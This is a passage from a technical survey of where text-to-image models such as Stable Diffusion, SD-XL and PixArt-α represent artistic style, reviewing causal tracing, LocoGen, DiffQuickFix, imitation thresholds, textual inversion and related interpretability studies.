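The vocabulary of art history is a separate weakness. *WP-CLIP* tested whether CLIP could score pictures on Wölfflin's five contrasts without further training. For each contrast the researchers encoded two words, such as "linear" and "painterly", and computed

score = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the picture's similarities to the two words. They then fine-tuned CLIP on 1,000 paintings that people had rated on the contrasts. The test set consisted of 800 computer-generated pictures with human ratings, and the results are rank correlations with those ratings:

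| Contrast | CLIP | CLIP after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or painterly | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Absolute or relative clarity | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| Closed or open form | −0.04 | 0.39 |
| Planar or recessional | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Multiplicity or unity | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Before fine-tuning, CLIP's scores were unrelated to the human ratings. This test cannot establish *WP-CLIP*'s conclusion that CLIP does not inherently capture these elements of style, because it compares pictures with words. It fails if the image vector lacks the information, but also if the text vector for "linear" points in an irrelevant direction. The second possibility is quite likely, since "open", "closed" and "absolute" rarely have Wölfflin's meaning in web captions.

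CLIP did much better on WikiArt with labelled examples than with style names, which is the same kind of gap. The improvement after fine-tuning doesn't settle whether CLIP's image vectors contain the contrasts, because the training changed both encoders. A linear probe on the frozen image vectors would be a better test.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on only one of the five contrasts. Given pairs of pictures with clearly different ratings, it picked the more linear one in 17 of 20 pairs. On each of the other four contrasts, it was right in 9 to 11 of 20, about what guessing would give. The terms "linear" and "painterly" describe visible marks more directly than the names of the other contrasts do.

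Ambiguous words also limit methods that highlight the parts of a picture matching a phrase. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, compared seven such methods on CLIP, using nearly 2,000 artworks in which annotators had marked saints, objects and symbols. The best method, CLIP Surgery, located 52% of the marked items in one collection and 29% in the other, by a lenient standard of overlap. In a survey, 33 people agreed closely about which method best highlighted the snake in Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve*, but much less about which best highlighted "lustful" in a portrait of a musician.

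The methods highlighted inconsistent areas for the thieves crucified beside Christ in Antonello da Messina's *Calvary*. Schneider infers that CLIP has no transferable visual concept of a thief. The word may again be part of the problem, since "thief" in a web caption more often means a burglar. Schneider tested objects and motifs, not movements, and took the readings from near the end of the encoder. A movement would be even harder to highlight, because it isn't confined to one part of a picture.

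## Are styles stored under their names in the first layers of the text encoder?

Unlike CLIP's image encoder, the text encoder of an image generator receives only words. The prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh" does not describe swirling brushstrokes, so the generator's weights must connect the name with the look somewhere. According to the lexical explanation, the text encoder's first layers could look up "Van Gogh" by name, as in an index.

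In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found what looks like such an index in Stable Diffusion. They used causal tracing, a method Kevin Meng and colleagues developed to locate facts in language models.

### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing compares three runs of the same prompt:

- In the clean run, the model generates a picture as usual.
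- In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the name, which are the vectors that stand for "Van" and "Gogh" before the first layer. The model may still paint a house, but not in Van Gogh's style.
- In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite the activations of one layer with those from the clean run.

If the style returns in the restored run, the clean activations of that one layer are enough to bring it back. The size of the recovery is the layer's indirect effect, so called because it measures the influence that the name has on the picture by way of that layer. Basu and colleagues measured it with the CLIP score S, the similarity between CLIP's vector for a picture x and its vector for the caption c:

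indirect effect = |S(x_restored, c) − S(x_corrupted, c)|

Suppose the score is 0.28 in the clean run, 0.20 in the corrupted run and 0.27 when one layer is restored. That layer's indirect effect is 0.07, which is most of the 0.08 lost to the noise.

The captions for style combined 80 everyday objects with seven styles, as in "airplane in the style of Van Gogh". Six of the styles were artists: Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Van Gogh, Leonardo and Michelangelo. The seventh was a movement, Baroque, so the results for style are mainly about artists' names. Other captions tested objects, colours and actions, such as "a blue car" and "a giraffe eating".

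### One layer in the text encoder

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes from CLIP and has 12 blocks. Each block contains a self-attention layer, which moves information between the tokens of the prompt, and a feedforward network. Basu and colleagues found that restoration brought the style back at only one of these 24 layers, the first self-attention layer, and only at the last token of the artist's name ("Gogh" in the example). This differs from Meng's result for language models, where facts depended mostly on feedforward networks in the middle layers.

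The same layer also matters for objects, colours and actions. It is as important for "blue" and "eating" as for "Van Gogh", so it can't be a store of styles in particular. At most, it is where the encoder looks up words of every kind.

The claim that there is only one such place also depends on a cut-off. For ten prompts per attribute, people judged which restored layers gave pictures faithful to the caption. The researchers used the lowest average CLIP score among the layers that passed as the cut-off for all the other captions. A layer that restored part of the style could fall below it and count as having no role. The CLIP score is also a crude measure of style, because a recognisable aeroplane raises the similarity to "airplane in the style of Van Gogh" whatever the brushwork looks like.

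### Many layers in the U-Net

Basu and colleagues found a different result in the U-Net, which removes the noise from the picture. They restored one of its 70 layers at a time, at every denoising step, while the name stayed corrupted. Many layers could bring an attribute back, most of them in the half of the network that enlarges the picture again, but the set of layers differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, actions or colours, while a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored actions.

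Basu and colleagues describe that first self-attention layer as storing knowledge about style, but its position in the network makes this unlikely. The prompt enters the U-Net only through the cross-attention layers, and the first of these comes after the first self-attention layer. At the first denoising step, the self-attention layer therefore works on pure noise and cannot contain anything about Van Gogh. At later steps it can, but only because earlier steps have given the unfinished picture some of his style. Restoring the layer at every step copies that style from the clean run into the corrupted one.

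On this reading, the layer represents how the picture looks instead of linking that look to a name. That fits the texture explanation quite well, since the U-Net's first layers work at its finest resolution, where brushwork would be visible. The copy also failed to bring back objects, which suggests that the U-Net processes style and subject matter partly separately.

In another experiment, they replaced the whole caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. Restoring certain layers still brought back the object named in the caption. The activations copied from the clean run must already have contained information about the object, so the later layers didn't need the caption.

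### Removing an artist by changing one matrix

Basu and colleagues used the finding about the text encoder to remove artists from the model. Their method, DiffQuickFix, changes only W_out, the matrix that the first self-attention layer applies to its result before adding it to the residual stream. Let k be the vector that reaches this matrix at the last token of "Van Gogh", and v the vector that the unedited layer produces for a replacement such as "painting". With W′ as the original matrix, the method chooses a new matrix W that minimises

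Σ ‖W k_i − v_i‖² + λ ‖W − W′‖²

The sum runs over all the names to be replaced. The first term makes each name produce the output of its replacement, and the second keeps the new matrix close to the old one. The solution needs no training:

W = (λW′ + Σ v_i k_iᵀ)(λI + Σ k_i k_iᵀ)⁻¹

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with k = (2, 0) for "Van Gogh" and (0, 2) for "painting", and that W′ left every vector unchanged. With λ = 1, the new matrix is

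W = [[0.2, 0], [0.8, 1]]

It turns "Van Gogh" into (0.4, 1.6), which is mostly "painting", and leaves "painting" at (0, 2). A smaller λ would bring "Van Gogh" even closer to (0, 2).

The edit takes less than a second. It removed the styles of Van Gogh, Monet, Dalí and the contemporary artists Greg Rutkowski and Jeremy Mann, as well as objects such as Snoopy and R2D2. Removing Van Gogh's style did not noticeably affect pictures in the style of Monet. Removing 50 artists' styles at once lowered the average CLIP score between the pictures and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. The same kind of edit in any later self-attention layer barely changed the pictures.

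The edit's failures are more informative about what the first layer contains. After the researchers removed Van Gogh, the prompt "Starry Night painting", which shares no token with "Van Gogh", still produced his style. When they replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in pictures of Paris scenery. The generator could evidently still paint both, and the edit had only removed one way of prompting for them. Basu and colleagues note that the edit leaves the concept in the U-Net, so a carefully optimised prompt might recover it.

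Other prompts are harder to explain if styles are stored only under their names. The edit still worked for the misspelling "van gog", as one would expect, but it also worked for "tormented Dutch artist" and "Dutch artist with one ear", which don't contain the name. This is weaker evidence if the unedited model wouldn't have produced a convincing Van Gogh from those descriptions either.

### Why the first layer might only look special

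If the text encoder looks up styles by name, we would expect causal tracing to point to an early state. But causal tracing could also point to the first layer even if styles aren't stored there, because noise spreads from the name to other tokens in later layers.

CLIP's text encoder passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The first self-attention layer's output at "Gogh" is a weighted mix of information from the tokens up to and including "Gogh", which no other layer has processed yet. Restoring that output adds information from the clean name back to the residual stream just after the noise has entered. From the second block on, attention can carry that information to every later token.

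If the researchers instead restore the fifth self-attention layer at "Gogh", the tokens after the name have already taken in noise over several blocks, and restoring one position does not remove it from the others. The later restoration would therefore have less effect even if the encoder retrieved the style in its sixth block. Restoring the embeddings would undo the corruption completely, but that would not show that the embeddings store the style.

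Findings on which tokens carry a prompt's meaning in CLIP make this more plausible. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) generated pictures from single tokens by keeping one of the text encoder's output vectors and replacing all the others with those of empty padding. In the generator that uses CLIP, most of the meaning was in one special token, probably the marker that ends the prompt, and the word tokens carried little. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) describes that marker as the only token able to collect information from all the others. If it collects the meaning of "Van Gogh" within a few blocks, restorations at "Gogh" after that point would have little effect.

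The effect's position at the last token of the name also needs no special explanation, because in an encoder that passes information only forwards, "Gogh" is the first token at which the whole name is available. Kaplan and colleagues found that in encoders of this type, when a single token could represent a whole expression, it was consistently the last one. In T5, which passes information in both directions, the token's position varied. For instance, in "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", "Gate" was enough to produce an image of the bridge.

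The spread of noise doesn't explain everything. It should produce a gradual decline over the first few layers, but Basu and colleagues report a single state. Their cut-off could have hidden the decline, though this hasn't been confirmed.

Arad and colleagues provide more direct evidence against a single location. They edited the same Stable Diffusion 1.4 text encoder, but changed feedforward networks in much deeper layers. For each edit, they searched for a vector that, placed at the last token of a phrase such as "the Prince of Wales", would make the encoder's final output resemble its output for the target, "Prince William". They then changed the feedforward network's weights to produce that vector. The edited prompt gave the intended picture 98% of the time on one set of edits, made at layer 9, and 93% of the time on another, made at layer 7.

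These edits show that an edit can succeed well beyond the first layer, though they leave open how far a successful edit confirms where information is stored. They concerned people, roles and objects, and used a different method from DiffQuickFix, so they don't establish that layer 7 or 9 would work for Van Gogh. Arad and colleagues also found that facial expressions, unlike most of their other cases, responded better to edits in the lower layers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single state holds every attribute.

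The deeper edits also affected related words. An edit that made apples look like something else changed "Granny Smith" too, and an edit to "cat" changed "kitten". Such an edit affects a phrase only to the extent that the phrase's vector resembles the edited one, so the vectors for "apple" and "Granny Smith" probably overlap by these layers. The vectors for "Van Gogh" and "Starry Night" apparently did not overlap enough in the first layer for the edit there to carry over. The comparison is between different concepts and uses a few chosen examples, but it is plausible that early layers respond mainly to particular words and later layers to what those words have in common.

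### Later models

The single state has not turned up in every generator. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on newer models:

| Generator | Text encoder | Single state in the text encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | a larger CLIP | Yes |
| SD-XL | two CLIP encoders together | No |
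| DeepFloyd | T5 | No |

They conclude that the state arises only when a generator uses one CLIP text encoder by itself. The U-Nets also differed, with clear effects in only 5% of the layers in SD-XL's and no strong effects in any of DeepFloyd's. The Reliable AI Lab, the University of Maryland group behind both studies, later described dependence on a single CLIP encoder as the main limitation of DiffQuickFix.

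The spread of noise could explain the differences between these models more simply than storage in the first layer. If the first layer stored the links between names and styles, it would be unclear why SD-XL, which also uses CLIP encoders, stores them differently. SD-XL has two encoders, so restoring a layer in one leaves a corrupted name in the other, and the U-Net receives both outputs. In T5, attention runs in both directions, so even the tokens before "Van Gogh" pick up noise at the first layer, and restoring one token repairs less of the prompt. The 2024 paper doesn't test this explanation. If it is correct, the single state depends on how the tracing interacts with the encoder, and is weak evidence of where any of these models stores styles.

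Because causal tracing failed, the researchers instead gave chosen layers of the U-Net a different prompt from the rest.

### Pictures from the middle of the text encoder

Noise is not the only way to find out what the text encoder has worked out by a given layer. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, stopped the encoder early and generated a picture from what it had so far. If h(l) is the set of vectors for all the tokens after layer l, the picture is

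I = Diff(LN(h(l)))

LN is the normalisation that the encoder usually applies after its last layer, and Diff is the rest of the generator. Without the normalisation, the pictures were meaningless. The researchers did this at every fourth layer of the text encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd.

In DeepFloyd, common animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8 of 24. Less common ones, such as the dik-dik (a small antelope), mostly needed the top layers. Their pictures typically showed some animal first, then one of the right general kind, and finally the right species. Portraits of celebrities likewise began as a human figure and showed a recognisable face only in the final layers. Toker and colleagues take this as evidence that the encoder retrieves knowledge gradually over many layers instead of finding it in one place.

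The CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 was less gradual. The first meaningful picture of an animal already looked much like the final one, and later layers mainly refined it. This is closer to a look-up, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 is one of the models in which Basu and colleagues found a single early state. The two results are compatible if the first layers identify the word and later layers add visual detail.

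The intermediate pictures, though, show when the information becomes usable for the U-Net, which may be later than when the encoder first retrieves it. The U-Net was trained on the encoder's final output, so an early layer could contain the right information in directions that the U-Net cannot use. The same problem makes text labels unreliable for the early layers of CLIP's image encoder.

Toker and colleagues tested animals, celebrities, objects and colours, but no art styles. If the encoder processes artists' names the way it processes animals' names, "Van Gogh" should give a recognisable picture from an earlier layer than the name of an obscure painter. Their result suggests that how often a name appears in the training data affects how the encoder processes it.

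### How many pictures a name needs

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) measured how an artist's frequency in the training data affects the finished picture. They define the imitation threshold as the smallest number of training images of an artist's work that a model needs to produce pictures recognisably in that artist's style. Finding it directly would require training many models that differ only in how many Van Goghs they received, which they estimate would cost about ten million dollars for a single artist.

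They instead compared artists within existing models. They took 400 classical and 400 modern artists and searched the training captions for each name. Only about 60% of the images with a matching caption contained what the caption named, so they also checked the images with a classifier. They then generated 1,000 pictures per artist and measured their similarity to the artist's own work with a network trained to recognise artistic style. Finally, they ordered the artists by number of images and looked for where the similarity jumped.

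The final version of the study, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2025), puts the threshold at 200 to 700 images, depending on the model and on whether it imitates faces or artists. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the threshold was about 300 images for classical artists and 210 for modern ones. Georges Braque, with about 7,500 images, and the lesser-known Cubist Albert Gleizes, with 581, are above both thresholds. An art expert's ratings of pictures for 20 artists largely agreed with the automatic similarity scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

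The dependence on frequency is weak evidence for the lexical explanation. It would appear if the model learns each artist under a name, but a model also needs pictures to learn a style. Captions that contain an artist's name and pictures that show the artist's style increase together, so the study cannot separate their effects. The study also doesn't show what happens below the threshold, because it measures similarity to an individual artist. A model trained on too few pictures by a minor Cubist might still paint a generic Cubist picture, as the category explanation would predict, and get a low score for it.

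Two exceptions involve names that captions often write in another form. The model imitated Gustav Adolf Mossa well, although the count for his full name was only 19 images. Captions often call him just "Mossa", a name with 15,850 images, so part of a name can apparently be enough to produce the style. The actor Thandiwe Newton appeared in few captions under that spelling but in over 12,000 as "Thandie Newton", and the text encoder gave the two spellings almost the same vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. Her example concerns a face, however, and not a style.

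The text encoder may also affect the threshold. The threshold was higher in Stable Diffusion 2.1, at about 330 images for classical artists and 290 for modern ones. Verma and colleagues suspect this is because the model uses OpenCLIP, a separately trained version of CLIP, instead of OpenAI's original. But version 2.1 was also trained on a larger dataset, in which 300 images are a smaller share of the total, so the encoder may not be the reason.

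### A style without a name

Textual inversion separates the style from its name more directly. Rinon Gal and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as a way to teach a generator something new from three to five pictures. They add an invented word to the vocabulary and use it in prompts such as "a painting in the style of S*". Its embedding v starts as a copy of the embedding of an ordinary word that roughly describes the examples. Training then adjusts v, and nothing else in the model, to minimise the usual error in predicting the noise ε that was added to the example pictures:

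v* = argmin_v E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(v))‖²

Here z_t is the noisy picture at step t, c(v) is the text encoder's output for the prompt containing the invented word, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. Afterwards, a prompt with the invented word produces pictures of new subjects in the style of the examples.

The invented word used in textual inversion appeared in no training caption, so the text encoder cannot have an entry for it. The generator can still produce the style when given the right vector in place of a name, so a style doesn't have to be stored under a name. Textual inversion also needs only a handful of pictures, whereas learning a style by name seems to take a few hundred. This suggests that the rest of the generator already has much of what it needs to produce an unfamiliar style, though the numbers are hard to compare because textual inversion trains intensively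 on its few examples.

Textual inversion does not rule out look-up for ordinary names. The learned vector might also combine features that the model already connects with words such as "thick paint" and "blue", rather than specify a style of its own.

The learned vector passes through the same first self-attention layer as "Van Gogh", so researchers could corrupt the vector with noise and then restore that layer's original output. If the style came back as it does for "Van Gogh", the layer's effect could not depend on a stored entry for a name.

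## Which layers of an image generator put a style into the picture?

A prompt enters a U-Net through its cross-attention layers, which normally all receive the same encoded text. In a 2024 study, Basu and colleagues withheld the artist's name from only a few of these layers and checked whether the style disappeared. They call this method LocoGen.

### Withholding a name from a few layers

LocoGen compares two prompts, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and "a painting". Let c be the text encoder's output for the first prompt and c′ its output for the second. Each cross-attention layer has two matrices, W_K and W_V, that turn the encoded prompt into the keys K and values V. In the chosen layers, LocoGen computes these from the prompt without the name:

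K = c′W_K, V = c′W_V

The other layers still receive c, and generation starts from the same noise as before, so any difference between the two pictures comes from the change in the chosen layers.

To find the layers that matter for style, LocoGen slides a window of m adjacent layers through the U-Net. At each position, it withholds the artist's name from the layers in the window, generates pictures for a set of prompts, and averages their CLIP scores against the original prompts. Withholding the name removes the most style in the window with the lowest average. The researchers used the smallest m that brought the score below a chosen threshold.

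LocoGen searches only adjacent layers, which keeps the number of combinations small. SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers, which form 54,740 sets of three, but only 68 of these sets consist of adjacent layers. However, LocoGen cannot find a style that depends on one early layer together with one late one.

The search gave these locations:

| Generator | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
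|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8–9 | 6–7 | 6–7 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8–9 | 6–7 | 6–7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8–10 | 8–10 | 7–9 |
| SD-XL | 70 | 45–47 | 15–19 | from 45 |

The layers that control style also control objects in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and facts in SD-XL. A "fact" here is who holds a position, such as British monarch.

DeepFloyd has no fixed location for style as a general category. Basu and colleagues could remove Van Gogh's style from layer 12 onwards, but needed layer 16 for Monet's. Facts also varied in location, with the British monarch at layer 6 and the US president at layer 12.

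The researchers also asked five people to rate 132 pairs of pictures, each with an original and a version edited with LocoGen to remove something. Ratings ran from 1 for no removal to 5 for complete removal. Basu and colleagues report success in 92.58% of cases, but they count every rating above 1 as a success. For style, 64% of the ratings were at least 3, only 37.5% were at least 4, and 14% were 5. For facts, 87% were at least 4. Withholding an artist's name from these few layers therefore usually weakens the style but seldom removes it.

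### Why causal tracing found so many more layers

Earlier causal tracing experiments showed that many layers of the U-Net could restore a style. This is compatible with LocoGen's result, because tracing copies a layer's activations from the clean run, and these contain information from the unfinished picture as well as from the prompt.

Tracing finds layers where information about the style is present, while LocoGen finds layers where the prompt supplies it. Suppose Van Gogh's name affects the image only at layers 8 and 9, and later layers turn that effect into swirls. In the clean run, layer 12's activations already contain the beginnings of swirls, so copying them into the corrupted run, as tracing does, restores the style. Withholding the name from layer 12, as LocoGen does, changes nothing because that layer gets the swirls from the picture passed on by earlier layers.

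Basu and colleagues describe what LocoGen measures as a direct effect. It is direct only in that they change the prompt where it enters the U-Net. The change still reaches the final picture through all the later layers and denoising steps.

Restoring a layer tests whether its activations are enough to produce the style, while withholding the name from a layer tests whether that layer needs to receive the name. A layer could pass either test and fail the other, so LocoGen's result doesn't show whether the style would appear if only layers 8 and 9 received the name.

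### Do other methods find the same layers?

Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *P+*, had already given different prompts to different layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose U-Net also has 16 cross-attention layers. In one demonstration, they gave "green lizard" to the coarse layers, which work at low resolution, and "red cube" to the fine layers, and the generator produced a red lizard.

Voynov and colleagues then tested 64 pairs of longer prompts, such as "Blue car, impressionism" and "Red house, graffiti". They gave every layer the first prompt, then switched the layers to the second in stages, starting with the coarsest. They used CLIP to measure which prompt's object, colour and style the picture matched. The object changed once the coarse layers had switched, but the colour changed only after the fine layers had too. Style fell in between, and they concluded that every layer contributes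 to it.

This does not necessarily contradict LocoGen's two-layer result, because LocoGen looks for the window of layers with the largest effect and does not show that the other layers have none. If every layer contributes something, withholding the artist's name from two of them should weaken the style without removing it, as the human ratings suggest. The two studies also use different definitions of style. LocoGen used artists' names, while the seven style terms in *P+* included watercolour, 3D rendering and graffiti. Only two of the seven, impressionism and pop art, were art movements, and the published averages do not separate them from the rest.

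Two other methods located style in SD-XL. *Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA* (2024) builds on LoRA, a technique for adapting a network by training a small addition to a frozen weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are narrow matrices. If W is 1,280 by 1,280 and the narrow side of B and A is 64, the addition has 163,840 trainable numbers, compared with 1.6 million in W. B-LoRA trains such additions in two blocks of SD-XL on a single picture. After training, the addition in one block holds the picture's content and the addition in the other holds its style. The researchers had chosen the style block by giving different prompts to different blocks, using colour words as a proxy for style.

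Colour is a poor substitute for style, since *Female Nude* repainted in blues would still be Cubist. *Training-free Color-Style Disentanglement for Constrained Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2025) treats colour and style as separate attributes that generators tend to mix in their features. A block that passes a colour test may therefore control the palette but not the brushwork.

*InstantStyle* (Wang, Spinelli and colleagues, 2024) specified style with a reference picture instead of words. It used IP-Adapter, an add-on that encodes the picture with CLIP's image encoder and feeds the result into the cross-attention layers alongside the prompt. If every layer receives the reference picture, its objects tend to appear in the new picture too. Wang and colleagues compared the layers and found one block that transferred style (colour, material and atmosphere) and another that transferred spatial layout.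 Supplying the reference picture to the style block alone was usually enough to transfer the style.

That result provides some of the evidence LocoGen lacks that a block is sufficient to produce a style, although Wang and colleagues identified the blocks by looking at the pictures. They also acknowledge that layout can be part of a style, in which case the layout block matters too. This probably applies to Cubism, where the arrangement of the planes is as distinctive as their colour.

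The methods number the layers differently. LocoGen counts single cross-attention layers, while B-LoRA and *InstantStyle* count blocks, most of which contain ten such layers. In the order in which the U-Net runs them, SD-XL's 70 layers are grouped as follows:

| Part of SD-XL's U-Net | Layers | Reported role |
|---|---|---|
| First downward group, two blocks | 1–4 | |
| Second downward group, first block | 5–14 | |
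| Second downward group, second block | 15–24 | Objects (LocoGen), layout (Wang and colleagues) |
| Middle block | 25–34 | |
| First upward group, first block | 35–44 | |
| First upward group, second block | 45–54 | Style (LocoGen, B-LoRA and Wang and colleagues) |
| First upward group, third block | 55–64 | |
| Second upward group, three blocks | 65–70 | |

By this count, all three methods place style in the same block, and LocoGen's windows for style and objects begin exactly where the two highlighted blocks begin. The match depends on LocoGen numbering SD-XL's layers in running order, as it does for the other generators. Wang and colleagues sometimes call their two blocks the fourth and the sixth, which fits the blocks' full names only if the count skips the middle block.

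When LocoGen discusses layer 8 of Stable Diffusion 1.5, it gives the total as 16 layers. Layers 8 and 9 of 16 come just after the middle of the U-Net, on the upward path, where *P+* lists the layers as working at a resolution of 16 by 16. However, LocoGen's appendix numbers the key and value matrices separately, from 0 to 31, so "8" could instead mean a matrix on the downward path.

The agreement on SD-XL is good evidence that this block matters for style, because the three methods used different inputs: artists' names, colour words and reference pictures. It is weaker evidence that the block is enough alone. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) calls B-LoRA's division between subject and style coarse-grained and reports that B-LoRA failed to recover a subject's appearance without the original picture's style. According to the supplement to the published version, *UnZipLoRA* (2025), one block could not capture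 pictures with fine details, so the method trains every block of the second upward group for style. Those blocks work at a higher resolution, which fits the finding in *P+* that fine layers contribute to appearance.

Later methods still use separate layers for content and style. Cohen, Nir and Shamir (2025), in *Conditional Balance*, measured how sensitive each layer is to style and to structure, then supplied each input only to the layers most sensitive to it. This improved control of colour and texture and reduced visible errors. *Abstract-LoRA* (2026) trains additions to several U-Net blocks on a style picture, then keeps only one addition because another carries the picture's objects. *CRAFT-LoRA* (2026) also trains content and style on separate sets of SD-XL layers.

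The success of these adapters is weaker evidence than LocoGen about how the original generator represents style. If training allows only one set of layers to learn the style, they will learn it as far as they can express it. The adapters' success therefore shows that those layers can influence style, but the unmodified generator may distribute it differently.

### Where the name enters and where the network paints

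Withholding the name shows where the prompt supplies a style, but the information needed to render that style may be stored elsewhere. A cross-attention layer could add a signal to the picture's vectors that indicates Van Gogh's style, and later layers could then produce the brushstrokes.

The resolution of the layers supports this. Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally produces pictures 512 pixels wide, so at 16 by 16 resolution each position covers a 32-by-32-pixel square. Each position can encode the kind of brushwork in its square but not every stroke, so the finer layers that follow have to produce most of the strokes. The style block in SD-XL also works at a low resolution, the lowest in its U-Net. In causal tracing, however, the many U-Net layers that could restore style included the first self-attention layer, which works at the highest resolution.

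OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on pictures from the generator Midjourney. LocoGen found the same locations in it as in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Basu and colleagues conclude that the locations depend more on the architecture than on the details of training. We would expect this if the locations are where a style's name enters the network, since further training can change how a style looks without changing where its name enters.

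Editing the layers does not settle which ones put a style into the picture. Basu and colleagues followed LocoGen with an edit called LocoEdit, which changes W_K and W_V in the chosen layers so that the last token of an artist's name produces nearly the same keys and values as "painting". It resembles their earlier edit to the text encoder, which also needs no training. The CLIP score for style fell most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, and less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL. On ordinary prompts, the average score fell only from 30.04 to 29.99.

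LocoEdit changes how the generator responds to a name, so it would work whether or not the layers it edits also store how to paint the style. To find out whether they do, a researcher could block the name "Van Gogh" and then supply one of his paintings as a reference picture through IP-Adapter, which has its own key and value matrices. If the style returned, the edit had stopped the name from triggering the style without removing the generator's ability to paint it.

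LocoEdit produced incoherent pictures in DeepFloyd. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the T5 text encoder, in which tokens after an artist's name also carry information about the artist. Changing the response to only the last token of the name therefore leaves part of that information in place.

### Are there style neurons?

The locations are still fairly large, so researchers have looked inside them for single neurons that respond to a style. Basu and colleagues did this in the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that LocoGen had identified. A "neuron" here is one of the 1,280 numbers in a key or value vector.

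In one study, researchers compared each neuron's values on prompts that named an artist with its values on the same prompts without the name. The artists were Van Gogh, Monet, Dalí, Picasso, Jeremy Mann and Greg Rutkowski. The researchers measured each difference with a z-score, which gives its size relative to the normal variation in the values. They then switched off the neurons with the largest differences while the generator was making a picture.

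Switching off 50 neurons weakened the styles, and switching off 100 weakened them further but also made the pictures worse. Basu and colleagues suggest that some of these neurons also carry information about other attributes. A hundred neurons is about 8% of the total, a small share but many more than one neuron per artist.

The researchers tested the edit on the same prompts they had used to choose the neurons, so it may work less well on new ones. They also chose the neurons by how they responded to a name. A neuron that responds to "Van Gogh" and "Monet" but not to "Cubism" could just be detecting a painter's name. It would help to compare the neurons for different artists and to switch off 100 random neurons as a control.

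Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features spread over many neurons. In 2024, Viacheslav Surkov, Chris Wendler and colleagues trained them on four blocks of SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SD-XL. The features in one block, the same one the other methods had picked out, mainly affected colour, lighting and style. Turning features up or down changed the pictures. Together with LocoGen's edits, this suggests that generators have directions and groups of neurons that control style. There is little evidence so far of a neuron dedicated to one artist, and neither experiment tested for a neuron that covers a whole artistic movement.

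### Artists in transformer generators

Diffusion transformers have no low-resolution middle layers where a style could enter. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied three of these models in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*. PixArt-α has 28 blocks with cross-attention and a T5 text encoder. SANA also uses cross-attention, but a small language model encodes its prompts. FLUX has 57 blocks and processes the prompt in a separate branch, which exchanges information with the image through shared attention.

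The data include 1,108 artists from WikiArt, along with animals, celebrities, landmarks, copyrighted characters and unsafe content. Each artist had 20 prompts for locating the style and 30 others for testing the result.

LocoGen tries every window, which takes a long time. Zarei and colleagues instead measured how much the tokens of the artist's name add to the picture at each block. For text token j and picture token i, the attention contribution is

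cont(i, j) = ‖Σ_h attn_h(i, j) · v_h(j) · W_h‖

The sum runs over the block's attention heads h. The weight attn_h(i, j) is how strongly the picture token attends to the text token in head h, v_h(j) is the text token's value vector, and W_h is the matrix that head h applies to its output. The double bars stand for the length of the resulting vector.

The formula includes the values because attention weights alone can be a misleading measure of how much each token contributes. With a single head, a token with a weight of 0.9 and a projected value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 5 contributes 1.

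Zarei and colleagues averaged the contributions over picture tokens, prompts and random seeds, then ranked the blocks. To check the ranking, they gave a neutral prompt, such as "a painting" instead of "a painting in the style of Picasso", to the top K blocks and the original prompt to the others. They used CSD, a network trained to compare artistic styles, to measure how much of the style remained. CSD should suit this task better than CLIP.

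In PixArt-α, using neutral prompts in only four of the 28 blocks removed the style of about 80% of the artists. Removing Picasso's style usually took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about 12. SANA's knowledge was in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-α's was more spread out, although some of its blocks repeatedly ranked highly.

The 80% figure depends on how well PixArt-α could already imitate the artists. Some of the 1,108 are obscure, and a generator needs a few hundred pictures by an artist before it can reproduce the style. If PixArt-α imitates an artist only weakly, a small change could push the imitation below the threshold. The result for Van Gogh, whom generators imitate well, may therefore be more typical of the artists people name in prompts.

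Van Gogh's 12 blocks are also hard to compare with the two layers that LocoGen found in Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the standards differ. Zarei and colleagues counted a style as removed only when the picture showed about as little of it as if the prompt had never named the artist. Human raters judged that few of LocoGen's pictures met that standard, so a stricter test might require more layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 as well.

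Zarei and colleagues compared their ranking with what they call a brute-force search of PixArt-α, using six blocks each time:

| Method | Fall in CLIP score | Fall in CSD score |
|---|---|---|
| Search of adjacent blocks | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |
| Attention contribution | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |

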